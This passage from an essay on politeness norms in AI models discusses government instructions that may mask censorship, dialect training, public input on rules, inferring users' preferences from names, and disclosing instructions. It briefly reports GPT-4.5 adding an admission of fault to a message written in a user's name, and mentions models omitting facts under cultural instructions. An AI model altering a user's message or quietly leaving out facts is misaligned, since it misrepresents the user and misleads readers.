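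All four versions could be equally courteous, so the resident couldn't recognise the last one by its tone. The instruction "Speak respectfully of our leaders" is even harder to classify. It might require only that the model use a minister's title, or it might forbid saying that a minister was wrong. In a country where insulting a ruler is a crime, it is also a legal instruction. To tell whether the instruction covers more than manners, a developer can check whether following it would remove any lawful criticism from the reply.

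A model can use local speech without adopting a government's political line. Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, reports that the UAE's Jais 3, from an Abu Dhabi university and the company Inception42, is designed to master Arabic dialects. The Jais platform can transcribe the dialects of 19 Arab countries. A government that wants local speech from ChatGPT therefore can't argue that the political line has to come with it. Jais also gives OpenAI an excuse to be flexible, since a government that dislikes OpenAI's terms can put more money into its own model.

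Even a developer that accepted only the first two instructions would need to check the resulting model. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts a model to a dialect with further training instead of building a new one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that further training for a warmer style made models less accurate, so training for a dialect could also change more than the dialect. If many of the training examples came from official announcements, the model might learn the view of the government they present along with their vocabulary.

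### A public process

The people affected by a model's norms of politeness could help choose them. They know which forms of address hurt, and they have more reason to accept a rule they have debated than one written by a company or a ruling family. OpenAI already publishes its Model Spec partly so that outsiders can criticise it, and says many changes came from public feedback.

Representation is the main difficulty. In early 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and model behaviour, but admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over 50 countries, there would be 20 from each, too few to detect a split between older and younger Koreans over verb endings. Community Alignment had thousands of participants, but they came from only five countries.

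At OpenAI, staff from several departments approve the final text, so the public only advises, and a larger sample would not change that. If the public decided by vote instead, a majority could impose its preferred forms of address on people who find them degrading. A public process is best suited to choosing defaults, which individuals can change for themselves.

### Inferring norms or letting people choose

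A model often has some evidence about which manners a user would like, such as the user's language, tone, and perhaps name. Inferring preferences from these cues spares people from filling in a form before they can ask a question. Under OpenAI's rules, such cues can change the model's tone and style but shouldn't change its stance on facts.

In some languages the model can't avoid it. If someone writes in Korean, the reply needs verb endings, and the polite ones are a sensible default for an adult stranger. The user's message supplies direct evidence here. A name is much weaker evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users of an English-language service want Korean conventions of address, and 18 of those 20 have Korean names. Of the other 980 users, 5%, or 49, also have Korean names. The chance that a user with a Korean name wants Korean conventions is then

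18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

A model that guessed from the name would be wrong about nearly three in four of these users. Many of them might have grown up speaking English, and some would resent a chatbot that treated them as foreigners. The guess could also affect more than forms of address. When Wedgwood and colleagues told GPT-5.4 a user's country, its answers about values changed a good deal but did not get much closer to the answers of people in that country.

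The 2026 Spec has several new pages on using context. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, and do so silently or naturally where possible. Silent adjustment is pleasant when the model guesses right, but if it wrongly infers from a surname that the user prefers formality, the user gets stiff replies without knowing why and so can't correct the mistake.

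Users could choose the norms themselves, though many will never open a settings menu. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT's Personalization menu already lets people pick a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use. A politeness setting could let them choose between "first name" and "surname and title" and decide whether the model should soften criticism. This would be more accurate than a list of nationalities, because a Korean who dislikes titles could choose first names.

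Inferring a user's norms and letting the user choose them work well together if the model infers only what it must and makes its guesses easy to change. It can match a user's formality from the first message. It should not assume a rank, a gender role or a wish for indirect criticism until the user states it, because a wrong guess about these would be more insulting or might hide information.

### Telling people about the instruction

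Users can't object to a cultural instruction if they don't know about it. OpenAI notes that users may not know about messages from a developer or from OpenAI, and that developers may not know about messages from OpenAI. OpenAI's promise to tell users about significant changes covers only its consumer products. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a system prompt when an operator wants to keep it private.

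A company can disclose its rule on manners without publishing the whole prompt. It has fair reasons to keep the rest confidential, since a prompt may contain business plans or safety measures, and few customers want to read three pages of instructions before changing a flight. A line such as "This assistant uses formal address. Change this" would let Min-ji choose to be called by her first name and would cost the airline almost nothing.

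The notice people need depends on what the instruction changes. A user rarely needs a notice in each reply about an honorific. If the model leaves out facts, a notice belongs beside the answer, where the user can act on it. If the model adds something to a message written in the user's name, as GPT-4.5 did with "my failure to check properly", the user needs to see the addition in a language they can read before sending the message.

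Recipients have a weaker claim to be told that a model made a message more polite. Secretaries have long improved their employers' letters without saying so, and a thank-you note would lose most of its value if it disclosed that software had added the courtesy. Director Park can reasonably expect the facts, the deadline and any apology in Anna's message to be hers, but he has less reason to care whether a model suggested "could you please".

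Disclosure is hardest when a developer has trained the norms into the model. The developer then has no prompt instruction to publish, and a notice about omitted material may never appear, because the model has learned to emphasise some facts over others without a rule to remove anything. OpenAI could still publish the aims of the training and the questions it used to test the result. If the global version of ChatGPT stays available in the UAE, people with access to both versions could also ask each the same question and compare the answers.
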